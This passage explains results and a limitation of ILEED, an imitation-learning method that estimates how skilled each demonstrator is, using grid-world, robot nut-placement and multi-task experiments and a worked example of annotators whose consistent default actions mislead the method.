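In a grid task with obstacles, nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. Cloning all ten gave an average reward of 0.18, while ILEED reached 0.91. When trained on human demonstrations of a robot placing a square nut on a rod, ILEED had an average success rate of 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method.

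Skill varied by state in only one of the experiments. Three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the others. The best of them scored 0.44, and ILEED scored 0.70 by combining their strengths. When all three were good at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 compared with their 0.94, so estimating skill slightly lowers performance when there is nothing to correct.

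ILEED treats poor demonstrations as random, but a default is consistent. If every annotator answers "right" when the goal is hidden, ILEED fits the data best by rating them all as fully skilled and treating "right" as the good policy.

The problem also remains when annotators have different defaults. In an example with five possible actions (the four moves and "stay"), three annotators default to "right" (50% of the labels), "left" and "stay" when the goal is hidden. Ordinary cloning mixes their answers, so it goes right half the time, with a loss of about 1.03. If skill can vary by state, ILEED can lower the loss to $0.5 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.80$ by treating the first annotator as perfect and the other two as random whenever the goal is hidden. Its policy would then go right every time.
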